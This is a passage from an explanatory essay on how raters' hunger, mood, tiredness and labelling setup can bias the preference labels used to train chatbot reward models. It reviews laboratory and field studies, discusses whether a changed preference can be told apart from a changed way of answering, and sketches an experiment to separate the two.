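A company with staggered shifts could copy the Swedish comparison cheaply. For a few hours each day, it would randomly assign pairs from one queue to raters who had just started and raters who were about to finish, and neither group could skip any. Detecting a change from 50% to 55% on evenly balanced pairs would take roughly 1,600 independent labels from each group, or fewer if the effect were closer in size to the one in the parole rulings. This would measure tiredness but not hunger. Isolating hunger would require controlling when raters eat, since those finishing a shift may have eaten more recently than those starting one.

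## Hunger, mood and tiredness in the laboratory and in rating work

Nobody could separate hunger from tiredness in the parole rulings, but in a laboratory, researchers can change hunger while keeping the task the same.

### Food choices, hungry and fed

March and Gluth (2025), in *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, tested 70 people in Hamburg twice, five to ten days apart. Participants fasted overnight before both visits, then drank a protein shake with a quarter of their daily calories on one visit and got nothing on the other. About half had the shake on their first visit. Over the session, hunger fell by 36 points on a 100-point scale with the shake and rose by 22 points without it. Mood questionnaires showed no difference between the two visits, so the results are unlikely to reflect irritability.

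On each visit, participants made 190 choices, each between two foods. The screen showed a picture of each food and its Nutri-Score, a label that grades nutritional quality from A to E. Participants had rated every food for taste and healthiness. They knew they would receive the food they chose in one randomly selected trial, so they had a reason to choose what they wanted to eat.

People preferred the tastier food on both visits, but more strongly when hungry. The difference in log-odds was 0.21 (standard error 0.10, p = 0.04), so if a fed person would choose two foods equally often, a hungry person would choose the tastier one 55% of the time. This evidence is fairly weak, but March and Gluth found a much stronger effect of hunger when they compared high-calorie foods with low-calorie ones.

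They also tracked participants' eyes and fitted a diffusion decision model to the choices. In this kind of model, a person collects noisy evidence from moment to moment and chooses once the evidence for one option reaches a threshold. Evidence counts for less if the person isn't looking at it. Suppose a chocolate bar is tastier than a cucumber, and the cucumber is healthier. While the person looks at the pictures, the evidence for the chocolate grows at a rate of roughly:

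ω × (chocolate's lead in taste) − (1 − ω) × φ × (cucumber's lead in health)

ω is the weight on taste, and φ is the fraction of the health information that still counts when the person isn't looking at the Nutri-Scores. The full model also discounts whichever food the person isn't looking at. Hunger raised ω and lowered φ. The table below uses the midpoints of the estimated ranges, which are wide for φ, and assumes the chocolate scores 1 higher on taste and the cucumber 4 higher on health. In the last row, half of the taste information counts in both states, because hunger did not detectably change how people discounted taste.

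| | Fed | Hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on taste (ω) | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Share of unseen health information that counts (φ) | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Evidence for chocolate while looking at the pictures | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Evidence for chocolate while looking at the Nutri-Scores | −0.58 | −0.13 |

While looking at the pictures, the fed person is undecided and the hungry person leans towards the chocolate. After looking at the labels, both lean towards the cucumber, the fed person clearly and the hungry person only slightly.

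The change in ω resembles the reward model in which distress changes the weights on accuracy and warmth, and it fits the view that state changes what people want. The change in φ looks more like an oversight. March and Gluth speculate that hungry people are less able or less willing to keep health in mind while they look at tempting food. Hunger may therefore change what a person wants and also cause a mistake in the same choice.

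Hunger did not detectably change how much evidence people required before choosing, or how strongly differences in value drove their choices. If hunger mainly made people hasty or erratic, we would expect it to change at least one of these.

Hungry participants looked at the tasty food for slightly longer. In a separate analysis, this accounted for 0.08 of a total effect of 0.27. The remaining 0.19 was not clearly different from zero, but it is most of the estimate, so attention probably explains only part of the effect.

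One weakness is that participants knew whether they had drunk a shake. March and Gluth cite an experiment in which people who expected a drink of water to reduce their hunger wanted food less after drinking it. Some of the difference found in Hamburg could likewise come from what participants thought a hungry person would choose.

### Money and sharing

The same participants also made choices unrelated to food (March, Ting and colleagues, 2026, *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*). In one task, they chose between a smaller bookshop voucher sooner and a larger one later, with delays of up to six months. In the other, they chose one of two ways to divide money between themselves and a charity they had picked. The researchers predicted that hunger would make people more impatient and more selfish.

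| Choice | Size of hunger's effect (log-odds) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasty or healthy food | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.049 |
| Sooner or later voucher | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Selfish or generous split | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

March and colleagues conclude that hunger affects choices about food but not other choices. The table doesn't support this, because the three estimates are almost the same size and differ mainly in precision. The true effect on either non-food task could be as large as 0.5, which would turn a 50–50 choice into a 62–38 one. The signs printed in the paper are also inconsistent, so it isn't clear whether hungry people were more or less selfish.

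The other measurements support their conclusion better. Hungry participants looked more at tasty food, but no more at sooner vouchers or selfish splits. In the diffusion model, hunger changed the weight on taste without detectably changing the weight on delay or on money for oneself. The one exception was that participants began each voucher choice leaning towards waiting, but less so when they were hungry.

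Earlier findings are mixed on whether hunger affects choices that don't involve food. According to March and colleagues, Skrynka and Vincent found in 2019 that hungry people were more impatient about rewards in general, including ones they couldn't eat. Other researchers have found that hungry people are more selfish, take more risks or behave less morally. But some have found that hungry people are more patient, and several found no effect. Häusser and colleagues ran five studies of selfishness and found that hunger increased it slightly when one of two people decided the outcome alone, but not when the outcome depended on both.

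Publication bias may have exaggerated the spillover in earlier work. March and Gluth expected this, so they chose a sample large enough to detect a smaller effect than had been reported. The type of food could also matter, because protein reduces hunger but carbohydrates supply the brain with glucose more directly. March and colleagues think a carbohydrate meal might have changed the other choices as well.

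### What hunger could do to preference labels

If hunger affects only choices about food, it should make no difference to the grief pair or to the great majority of prompts. It might matter when the user wants a recipe or a meal plan. A hungry rater could favour the richer dish and overlook that the user mentioned high blood pressure several paragraphs earlier. The rater would then be mistaken about what the user needs, much as the hungry participants neglected a label they weren't looking at.

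Even for recipes, the effect may be smaller than in the laboratory. Raters read about food instead of seeing it in pictures, and they don't get to eat the dish they choose. March and colleagues cite a study in which people made healthier choices when they saw words such as "50% tasty" instead of photographs.

If the laboratory effect carried over in full to rating work, and a fifth of the labels on recipes came from hungry raters, raters would choose the richer of two evenly matched recipes 51% of the time instead of 50%. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, training would multiply the model's odds of giving the richer recipe by about 1.5.

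Recipes would be useful in an experiment on raters because hunger is most likely to affect how raters judge them. A developer could have each rater judge a mixture of recipe pairs and pairs of replies to bereaved users, once before a meal and once after it. If hunger changed which recipes the raters preferred but not which replies, this would support the domain-specific account. If it changed neither, the raters might not have been hungry enough.

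The experiment would need many raters. The Hamburg participants made 190 choices per task on each visit, but hunger affected them differently, so extra choices from the same people add little. With the same precision as the Hamburg experiment, a developer would need about 130 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 in food choices, and about 280 to 410 people for choices like those about vouchers and sharing.

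### Feelings as information

A bad mood is not about anything in particular, so it could affect judgments of almost any reply. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed an influential explanation in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). When people evaluate something, they implicitly ask themselves how they feel about it, and they can mistake a feeling from another source, such as a bad night's sleep, for a reaction to the thing they are judging.

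*Mood as Information* (Schwarz and Clore, 2003), a retrospective, contrasts the idea that people use their mood as evidence when making a judgment with the idea that a sad mood works by bringing sad memories to mind. To separate the two explanations, Schwarz and Clore gave some people an irrelevant cause to blame for their mood. The memories would still be there, so the mood should still affect the judgment if it worked through memory. If people were using the feeling itself as evidence, the effect should disappear once they had a reason to disregard it.

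In the first experiment, 61 undergraduates described a happy or sad event from their own lives while sitting in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The researchers told some of them that the room had made earlier visitors tense and depressed. Students who described a sad event reported lower satisfaction with their lives, unless they could blame the room for their mood.

In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 students on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students were more satisfied on sunny days. The interviewer pretended to be calling from out of town, and began some of the calls by asking, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" In those calls, the difference between sunny and rainy days disappeared. As in the first experiment, the reminder changed answers only among people in a sad mood.

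Someone who is hungry after missing lunch still wants bread when a colleague points out the missed meal, but the students on rainy days stopped giving lower ratings once they noticed the rain. This suggests that the students would not have endorsed the rain's influence. If mood affects raters in the same way, the effect is an error by the rater's own standards, as the bias view holds.

The theory also predicts that a feeling should influence judgment most when people no longer connect it with its cause. Schwarz and Clore distinguish moods from emotions such as anger, which are directed at something. Someone who is angry about a particular insult is less likely to mistake that anger for a reaction to something else. Once the anger has faded into general irritation, the person may no longer connect it with the insult. A rater who has just read a description of abuse knows why they are upset,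 but an hour later they may find every reply annoying.

The influence of mood also depends on the question. When people in a happy mood judge how well a sad story made them sad, they tend to conclude that it failed. A cheerful rater might therefore enjoy a message of condolence more than a miserable rater does, but rate it as less moving.

### Larger tests of the weather study

Simonsohn (2015) points out in *Rain & Happiness* that the weather effect was very large. Among students who had no reminder of the weather, it was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, or about one standard deviation. Other research has found a smaller difference, about 1.5 points on the same scale, between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed.

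The estimate was also imprecise. Two kinds of weather and three versions of the call made six groups, each with about 14 people if the groups were equal. With groups that small, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.25 points either way.

Much larger samples show no similar effect. In an Australian household survey with 90,000 observations, the effect of weather on life satisfaction was, in Simonsohn's words, "basically zero", though a survey that large can also detect effects too small to matter. Lucas and Lawless studied a million Americans and found no effect. Because people may get used to the weather, they also looked at days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season, or that differed from the days before, and found no larger effect.

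These surveys refute the claim that a rainy day noticeably lowers life satisfaction. They are weaker evidence about mood, because they didn't measure it. Weather may be a poor way to change someone's mood. *The effects of weather on daily mood* (2008), an online diary study of 1,233 people, linked temperature, wind and sunlight to negative mood, but Simonsohn calls the effect of weather on mood tiny. If sunshine improved mood by a tenth of a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of mood raised satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, sunshine would raise satisfaction by only 0.03 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on the ten-point scale. Simonsohn accepts that the theory could be right even though the weather result did not replicate.

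Researchers can better test whether mood affects people's answers by changing their mood directly. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* (2021), researchers put people in a good or bad mood and then asked about their work, health and personality. Most participants' moods changed, but their answers changed little or not at all, and repeating the experiment gave the same result. Mood may have affected a few answers, such as those about job satisfaction and support from colleagues, but with so many questions, some of these differences could be due to chance.

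People have often thought about their jobs and health, so they may already have opinions about them. A rater who reads two unfamiliar replies has no existing opinion of them, so mood could have more influence. This experiment therefore doesn't rule out an effect of mood on preference labels, but it makes a large effect on every kind of judgment less plausible.

Mood can also push judgments the opposite way. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (2016) describes an experiment in which people rated funny film clips more highly after an unpleasant film than after a pleasant one. In another, people who had spent time in a pleasant room rated their lives more highly but their own housing less highly, presumably because it looked worse by comparison. A rater who has just read several disturbing conversations might likewise rate an ordinary reply higher than usual. A developer would have to find out whether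 mood raised or lowered the scores before correcting for it.

Most of these experiments asked for absolute ratings, so they are more relevant to a 1-to-7 quality grade than to a preference label. A mood that lowers a rater's opinion of both replies equally doesn't change which one the rater prefers.

### Time of day and fatigue in search ratings

Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, looked for such effects in several hundred thousand labels that Microsoft collected to evaluate its search engine, Bing. Raters graded how good a web page was for a given search on a five-level scale from "bad" to "perfect". The researchers converted the grades to a 0 to 100 scale, so one level is worth 25 points. The raters were trained, regularly audited and paid by the hour, which removes much of the incentive to rush.

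| Influence on the score | Size, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Hour of the day | −3.79 to +2.71 around the average |
| Day of the week | −1.02 to +1.22 around the average |
| Each hour of a working session | +1.09 |
| Each previous score in the session | +0.013 |
| Each previous page from the same website | +0.5 |

The scores were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. and highest from the morning to the early afternoon, with a range of 6.5 points, about a quarter of one level. This difference hardly matters for a single label, but Bing usually compares search algorithms that differ by a few points at most. If raters scored one algorithm's results at night and another's at lunchtime, the time of day could affect which one looked better.

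If stricter raters tend to work at night, that could explain some of the daily pattern. Thomas and colleagues allowed for this by giving each rater a separate baseline in their statistical model, and the effect of the hour remained. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't simply due to different people working at different hours, though the estimate still depends partly on comparisons between raters. A stronger test would compare each rater only with themselves at other hours.

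Differences between the pages shown at different hours are harder to rule out. Raters saw pages in random order within a session, but nobody randomly assigned pages to hours of the day. If more obscure searches entered the queue at night, night-time scores would fall even if raters were as alert as at noon.

Thomas and colleagues suggest that the daily pattern may reflect mood, since other research has found that people smile more and write more cheerful posts at certain hours, but they did not measure their own raters' mood. The weekly pattern also varied by country. For example, American raters gave sharply higher scores at weekends, and Spanish raters gave very low ones on Mondays.

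The rise in scores within a session looks more like fatigue. As a session went on, raters spent less time on each page, and their scores varied less and drifted towards good grades. The researchers think tired raters begin to assume a page is adequate instead of checking it. Practice would also make raters faster, but there is no obvious reason for it to make them more generous.

However, scores rose over a session only during the day. At night, they fell the longer people worked. If tiredness simply made raters approve more pages, the effect should be at least as strong at 4 a.m. as at 5 p.m. Perhaps the effect of tiredness depends on the hour, or time in the session is correlated with something else, such as which jobs people start late in the evening.

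In April 2021, one of the team's daily measures also dropped suddenly by almost 1.5 points, when its usual daily variation was about 0.1. The drop came mainly from raters in a few countries and disappeared when the team collected new labels. A religious festival observed by many people in most of those countries had begun at about the same time. The team never interviewed the raters, so it can only guess that fasting or lost sleep was responsible. The episode shows that a change shared by many raters can shift the average of tens of thousands of labels, and that collecting new labels can reveal the shift.

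### Influences unrelated to the body

Factors unrelated to how raters felt also affected the labels in the same data. If raters graded the first page in a session "bad", they were 9% more likely to give later pages the same grade. This anchoring faded after about ten labels.

Raters also gave a page half a point more for every page they had already seen from the same website. This effect was almost unrelated to how long they had been working. It is the opposite of the satiation example, in which a consoling opening appealed less to the rater each time they read it. Web pages and chatbot replies are different enough that both effects could be real, but a developer should not assume that repetition makes raters like something less.

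Some of Bing's raters saw two pages of search results side by side and chose the better one. In about 50,000 labels on 5,000 pairs, experienced raters favoured the page on the left by about 2%. The bias was much larger among untrained raters. When Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 of them a normal white page and a copy with a glaring green background, 32% chose the green page when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right.

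The difference is equivalent to a score gap of 0.57, nearly three times the effect of hunger on food choices in Hamburg. It is also much easier to deal with, because showing each reply equally often on the left and right balances it out.

The previous item can also affect a rating. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) reports that, in three crowdsourced datasets, giving one item a label could make raters more or less likely to give the next item the same label. A poor item could therefore raise or lower the next score. Giving each rater the items in a different random order prevents these effects from always favouring the same replies.

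### Drift while labelling hateful speech

Raters' judgments can shift during a task even when the items are unrelated. In the doctoral thesis *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) reports that people became less likely to label a statement as hateful or offensive as they worked through more statements. The trend was statistically significant, but Beck describes it as small.

As at Bing, raters found fewer faults the longer they worked. Any of three explanations could produce this trend. Raters may have grown tired, if looking for a reason to object takes effort. After reading dozens of hostile posts, they may have learned what is normal in the dataset and raised their threshold for calling something offensive. Or they may have become less sensitive to the language.

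Breaks could help to distinguish tiredness from learning. If raters become less willing to flag posts because they are tired, their flagging rate should recover after a night's sleep, but it should stay low if they have learned a new standard.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, shows that drift can differ between people. Two annotators went through examples in random order and marked the ones they found annoying. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels levelled off after the first fifth of the items, as we would expect if that person was still learning the task. The other's rate was flat within each of two batches but jumped between them, rising from 5.6% to 10.0% for papers from 2026.

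Tiredness that builds up during a session cannot easily explain this jump, because the rate did not rise within either batch. The annotator may have been in a different mood, since they labelled the batches on different days. They may also have changed their standard, since the researchers had analysed the first batch before the second was labelled. We can't tell which from one jump in one person.

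The annotators also labelled 80 items twice without being told which were repeats. One changed 19 labels (24%) and the other changed 13 (16%). These rates are close to the 15–24% that Thomas and colleagues cite from research on people who unknowingly graded near-identical documents twice. In only some of those collections, changes were more common when more time had passed between gradings. The surveys that asked people to repeat a choice a week later found no such increase, so the effect of time on consistency may depend on the task.

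How a developer sets up the task can also affect the labels. In Beck's experiments, labels changed significantly depending on whether raters classified each post on one screen or in two steps on separate screens. A company that redesigned its labelling page mid-project could easily mistake the resulting shift in labels for a change in its raters.

### What raters say about their own condition

Some raters think mood affects their labels. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) interviewed nine crowd workers about labelling misogynistic tweets. One said that on some days they might feel people had become too sensitive, and so would label a borderline tweet as not hateful. Mood could plausibly change a label this way, but people can be wrong about what influences them, as the Israeli parole board members probably were about the order of cases.

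The rating studies cannot test such accounts because they infer raters' condition from the time, the date or the number of items completed. *Who and What?* (2026) examines how annotators' characteristics and the language of a post affect labels for offensive speech. It lists item order, working environment and raters' self-consistency among the factors it does not consider. None of these studies collected raters' reports of how hungry, tired or upset they were and compared them with preference labels for chatbot replies.

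Another worker in the interviews would keep going on other tasks but had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech. Such breaks may make recorded session times misleading. If the software treats each return as a new session, the most distressing work will appear to come from people who have only just started. If it ignores short breaks, as Thomas and colleagues did for breaks of up to an hour, it will count time away from the screen as time spent working.

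## Whether data can tell a changed preference from a changed way of answering

Suppose a developer recorded raters' tiredness and found that they chose the more accurate of two otherwise similar replies 69% of the time when rested and 60% when tired. Tired raters may care less about accuracy, or they may care just as much but read less carefully. If they only read less carefully, the scores based on their rested choices are right for both states, and the reward model has nothing new to learn from their tired choices about what they want.

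### One pair fits both explanations

Both explanations fit into the Bradley-Terry formula if we add a factor β(s) for how carefully the rater answers in state s:

P(rater in state s chooses A over B) = σ(β(s) × [r(x, A | s) − r(x, B | s)])

This β(s) is separate from the β that weights the drift penalty in training. A rater with a very high β(s) almost always picks the reply they score higher, and a rater with a β(s) of zero picks at random.

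| | Carefulness | Score gap | Product | Chance of choosing the accurate reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Tired and less careful | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Tired and less keen on accuracy | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |

More labels on this pair would make the 60% estimate more precise, but the last two rows pose an identification problem, which means that no number of these labels could tell the two explanations apart.

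Confusing the two can cause large measurement errors. *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (2025) estimates that on one complex but commonly used task, ignoring errors from inattention biases the median person's measured risk aversion by 50%.

### What a second pair adds

Carefulness multiplies every score gap, so a drop in carefulness should shrink the gap for every pair of replies. Suppose the developer also has two equally accurate replies, and rested raters choose the warmer one 83% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.6.

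| | Accuracy pair | Warmth pair |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 69% | 83% |
| Tired, half as careful | 60% | 69% |
| Tired, accuracy counts half as much | 60% | 83% |

Carelessness could also mean answering some comparisons at random. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model with some probability and otherwise choose at random. If tired raters followed the model 52% of the time, the two pairs would fall to 60% and 67%, which is hard to distinguish from halved carefulness. Some pairs in which one reply is obviously better are worth including because they separate the two explanations. Where rested raters choose the better reply 98% of the time, halved carefulness would lower that to 88%, while choosing at random 48% of the time would lower it to 75%.

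A habit, such as picking the left-hand reply, can push a choice rate from 69% to below 50%, which neither kind of carelessness can do, because a careless rater at worst guesses. Suppose the accurate reply is always on the right, and tired raters pick the left-hand reply without reading in 40% of comparisons. They will then choose the accurate reply only 41% of the time, although they prefer it as much as ever. If the software randomises the order, half of those unread choices land on the accurate reply and the rate is 61%. This removes the apparent reversal, and the remaining drop from 69% looks like ordinary carelessness.

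Randomising the order of the replies doesn't correct for habits tied to the reply itself, such as picking the longer one. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model by Bugakova and colleagues that estimates how strongly each worker responds to irrelevant features such as screen position. A developer could add length to these features, but would first have to decide that preferring long replies is a habit rather than a taste.

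### What more choices cannot reveal

The two pairs show that accuracy lost ground to warmth when raters were tired. They don't show whether accuracy came to matter less or warmth came to matter more:

| Explanation of the tired raters' choices | Carefulness | Accuracy gap | Warmth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy matters half as much | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Warmth matters twice as much | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

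In both rows, the products are 0.4 and 1.6, so the choice rates are 60% and 83%. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because doubling every score in one state and halving the carefulness in that state leaves every choice probability unchanged.

Shejole and colleagues face the same problem when they estimate how reliable each worker is. They solve it by fixing the spread of the scores, which is enough because they assume all workers share one set of scores. A developer could treat the rested and the tired rater as two workers and apply the same method, but this would assume that tiredness never changes preferences, when the developer is trying to find out whether it does.

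Halving or doubling all the scores in a state doesn't change their order, so a developer who only wants to know which reply tired raters prefer can ignore the ambiguity. It matters when the developer combines scores across states. Averaging the earlier calm and distressed raters' gaps of 0.8 and −0.4 gave 0.2, and training favoured the accurate reply by about 7 to 1. But if distressed raters are a third as careful as calm ones, the same labels imply that their true gap is −1.2. The average is then −0.2, and the same training favours the warm reply by about 7 to 1.

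When raters give scores instead of choices, a changed score may reflect a change in how they use the scale rather than in what they prefer. Raj (2026) points out in *PEBS* that some people bunch their ratings on a 0–100 scale while others spread them out. Giving each PRISM participant their own slope and baseline cut the typical error in predicting their scores from 25.5 points to 23.3, but did not improve predictions of which reply they would prefer. If tired raters bunch their scores, a 20-point difference between two replies might shrink to 10 even though their preference is as strong as before.

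All this assumes the developer knows which state each label came from. If not, the developer can learn even less from pairwise labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that such labels alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more replies are necessary. For example, suppose half the raters rank a practical reply first, a consoling reply second and a referral third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. But in the full rankings the consoling reply always comes second, whereas indifferent raters would put it first a third of the time.

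### The same problem in economics

Economists ran into this difficulty with state-dependent utility, where probability plays the role that carefulness plays for raters. A person's choices under uncertainty depend on each outcome's utility multiplied by the probability of its state, and observers see only the choices. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, show that we can replace the person's probabilities with others, rescale the utilities to compensate, and predict the same choices.

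Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed. She privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She values a dollar 81 times as much if he is well enough to enjoy it with her, so she will pay at most $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. An observer who assumed that money is worth the same to her either way would conclude that she thinks he is 90% likely to recover.

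Tsakas's solution is to have the wife bet on which treatment her husband received. Suppose he has joined a trial in which he is equally likely to get a new drug or a placebo. An experimenter offers her bets that he got the placebo, some that apply only if he recovers and some only if he doesn't. Once his health is settled, she has no reason to care which pill he took, so these bets do reveal her beliefs. Say she puts the chance of placebo at 25% if he recovers and 56% if he doesn't. These average to the known 50% only if she thinks his overall chance of recovery is about 20%. Her estimate of his chance of recovering on the placebo is therefore 25% × 20% / 50%, or 10%, which is also her estimate of his chance without the trial.

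The method needs an assumption too, that the wife has no stake in which pill he took. But the experimenter can choose a question for which the assumption is plausible.

### Values and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They prove the more general result that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This holds because a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the person wanted.

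When a strained rater picks the consoling reply, the rater may have wanted consolation for the user and chosen correctly, or may have wanted practical advice and chosen wrongly because of the strain. Both explanations predict the same label, and they can also predict the same label in every other case.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation also fails. A computer program that describes a person who wants certain things and pursues them sensibly is about as long as one that describes a person who wants the exact opposite and always acts against their own wishes. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that people want nothing and follow a script. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that any account of human values that people would find reasonable is more complicated than these.

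A reward model can fit raters' choices while implying, implausibly, that they want the opposite of what they choose. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies reward learning from several experts, some of whom may be adversarial. Reversing the sign of both the scores and the trust in each expert leaves the fit to the data unchanged, but the two versions train opposite behaviour. Requiring the trust term, which here represents a rater's carefulness, to be positive prevents this.

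Systematic errors are harder to rule out. Shejole and colleagues describe a model by Ferrara and colleagues in which each evaluator adds a fixed amount to the scores of a favoured group of items. Suppose the favoured group is consoling replies and distress adds 1.2 to their scores. Ferrara and colleagues would call the 1.2 a bias, but someone who thinks distress changes what raters want would use the same formula and call the 1.2 a preference.

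### Ways around the limit

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think inferring preferences is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about values and rationality that they did not get from observing behaviour.

A developer might assume, for instance, that tiredness doesn't change whether raters prefer a correct sum to an incorrect one. If tired raters choose the correct sum 88% of the time instead of 98%, they are about half as careful, and the developer can use that to estimate their true score gaps on everything else. These estimates will be wrong if raters check sums carefully but skim condolences, or the reverse.

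Another option is to limit how often the inferred preferences can change. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies agents whose rewards vary over time. Countless reward functions fit any such behaviour, since an agent that walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. The paper's algorithm efficiently finds an explanation with the fewest changes. For raters, this might mean a few changes per shift instead of a new preference with every label. However, the method assumes that the agent's choices are always equally random, so it would treat a period of careless answering as a change in what the rater wants.

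#### Response times

How long raters take to choose provides a second measurement. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a diffusion model like the one March and Gluth fitted to hungry people's food choices. Here the score gap g sets how fast evidence builds up, and a is the threshold for choosing:

chance of choosing A = σ(2 × a × g)

average decision time = a × tanh(a × g) / g

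A low threshold means a hasty rater. Choices depend on a times g, as before, but decision times depend on the two in a different way:

| | Threshold | Score gap | Chance of choosing A | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 1 | 0.4 | 69% | 0.95 |
| Tired and hasty | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.25 |
| Tired with a weaker preference | 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |

Haste would cut decision time by about three quarters, while a weaker preference would lengthen it slightly. Most labelling software could record decision time at almost no cost.

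Tired people are not always hasty. If tiredness made a rater take in evidence half as fast, the data could not distinguish them from a rater with a weaker preference. The formulas also leave out reading time, which Sawarni and colleagues note may depend on the text. For two long replies, reading could take up most of the response time. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on preferences between images, where reading time matters less.

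Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, rely on weaker assumptions. They prove that if response times meet a simple condition, choices reveal preferences whatever the distribution of the noise. Researchers could use this result to establish that tired raters really favour the consoling reply, but not whether tiredness had misled them.

#### Stated reasons

The developer could also ask the raters. If a rater admits to not having read the second reply, the label reflects a changed way of answering. Raters' explanations of why one reply seemed better are less reliable. In Wu's experiment, people justified choices they had never made. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. So tiredness may also affect how a rater explains a choice.

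#### Learning from mistakes

Errors can even help an observer infer someone's preferences, if the observer understands the errors. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and measured how well a program could infer their goals. When the program had the correct model of the bias, it often learned more than it could from a rational person. In one example, a rational driver stays in lane whether or not they like speed, because overtaking wouldn't benefit them overall. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake anyway, which reveals the preference.

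A rater who wavers chooses the better of two replies 69% of the time when the reward gap between them is 0.8 and 83% of the time when it is 1.6, so we can estimate the size of the gap from their preference labels. We couldn't do this with a rater who never wavered, because they would choose the better reply 100% of the time in both cases.

When Chan and colleagues treated systematic biases as noise, the program's inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. Knowing the type of bias, even without its exact strength, led to better inferences than assuming noise. This is a good argument for modelling the effects of tiredness, though the researchers knew the bias in their simulations because they had programmed it themselves.

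### An experiment that could separate the positions

An experiment on sleepiness shows one way a developer might tell the two apart. Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie (2014), in *Sleepiness, Choice Consistency, and Risk Preferences*, randomly assigned morning and evening types to sessions at 7:30 a.m. or 10 p.m. The 202 participants each made 50 choices about dividing tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. Those tested at the wrong time of day for their type took more risks, but their choices were no less consistent with one another. Random carelessness would have made the choices less consistent, so the added risk-taking looks more like a changed preference. However, a consistency test can't detect an error that someone makes the same way every time.

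In *Nighttime Ethics*, Dickinson (2026) had 105 people make moral choices both in the afternoon and between 3 and 5 a.m., in random order. At night they were sleepier (7.4 versus 4.0 on a nine-point scale) and answered more slowly. More of them also claimed the top prize in a dice game where lying hurt no other participant, but there was no clear change in choices that affected other participants' payments. The second result is mildly reassuring because raters usually choose on behalf of someone else.

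A developer could recruit about 200 raters for two sessions a week apart, each after two hours of ordinary labelling. Raters would take a 30-minute break before one of the sessions, chosen at random. A random half would eat during the break and the others afterwards, to separate the effect of food from that of rest. The developer could instead randomise shift times, if raters can't swap shifts. Castillo and colleagues did not let participants switch times, and about four fifths of those who signed up came, whether or not the hour suited them.

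Each session would mix several kinds of comparison:

- pairs with one obviously better reply
- pairs that differ only in accuracy or only in warmth
- practical and consoling replies to a stranger's problem
- practical and consoling replies to a problem that the rater described beforehand
- unannounced repeats with the sides randomised again

*Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, included repeats of this kind at least eight questions after the original, and raters gave the same answer on 8 of the 12 repeats. The software would record response times and prevent skipping. A random half of the raters would see instructions that mention usefulness first, and the rest would see instructions that mention kindness first.

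Detecting carelessness takes the fewest labels with lopsided pairs, where most raters prefer the same response. Detecting a fall from 83% to 69% would take about 140 independent labels in each condition, while detecting a fall from 69% to 60% would take about 440.

| Position | Expected result when raters miss the break |
|---|---|
| State is noise | Choice rates stay the same or all move towards 50%, and none reverses |
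| State is a bias | Obvious pairs hardly change, but raters lean towards consolation even for strangers, and withdraw the choice when reminded that they are tired |
| State changes wants | Raters lean towards consolation for their own problems, much less for strangers', and stand by the choice when reminded |
| No settled preference | On close pairs, the wording of the instructions matters as much as the break and can change the direction of its effect |

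Raters would make similar choices on any single pair whether their state biased their answers or changed what they wanted. The experiment therefore has to distinguish the two by varying who receives the reply and checking whether raters stand by their choice. This assumes that a want deserves more weight when it concerns the rater's own life and persists after the rater is reminded of its cause. That assumption is a value judgment that can't be derived from the labels, so the developer should state it before collecting any.

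## Which state should count, and whether an AI system may change it

Even if that experiment showed that tired or upset raters really do want different replies and stand by their choices, the labels would not show whose preferences the chatbot should serve. One possible reason to favour a state is that people in it are better at predicting what they will want later.

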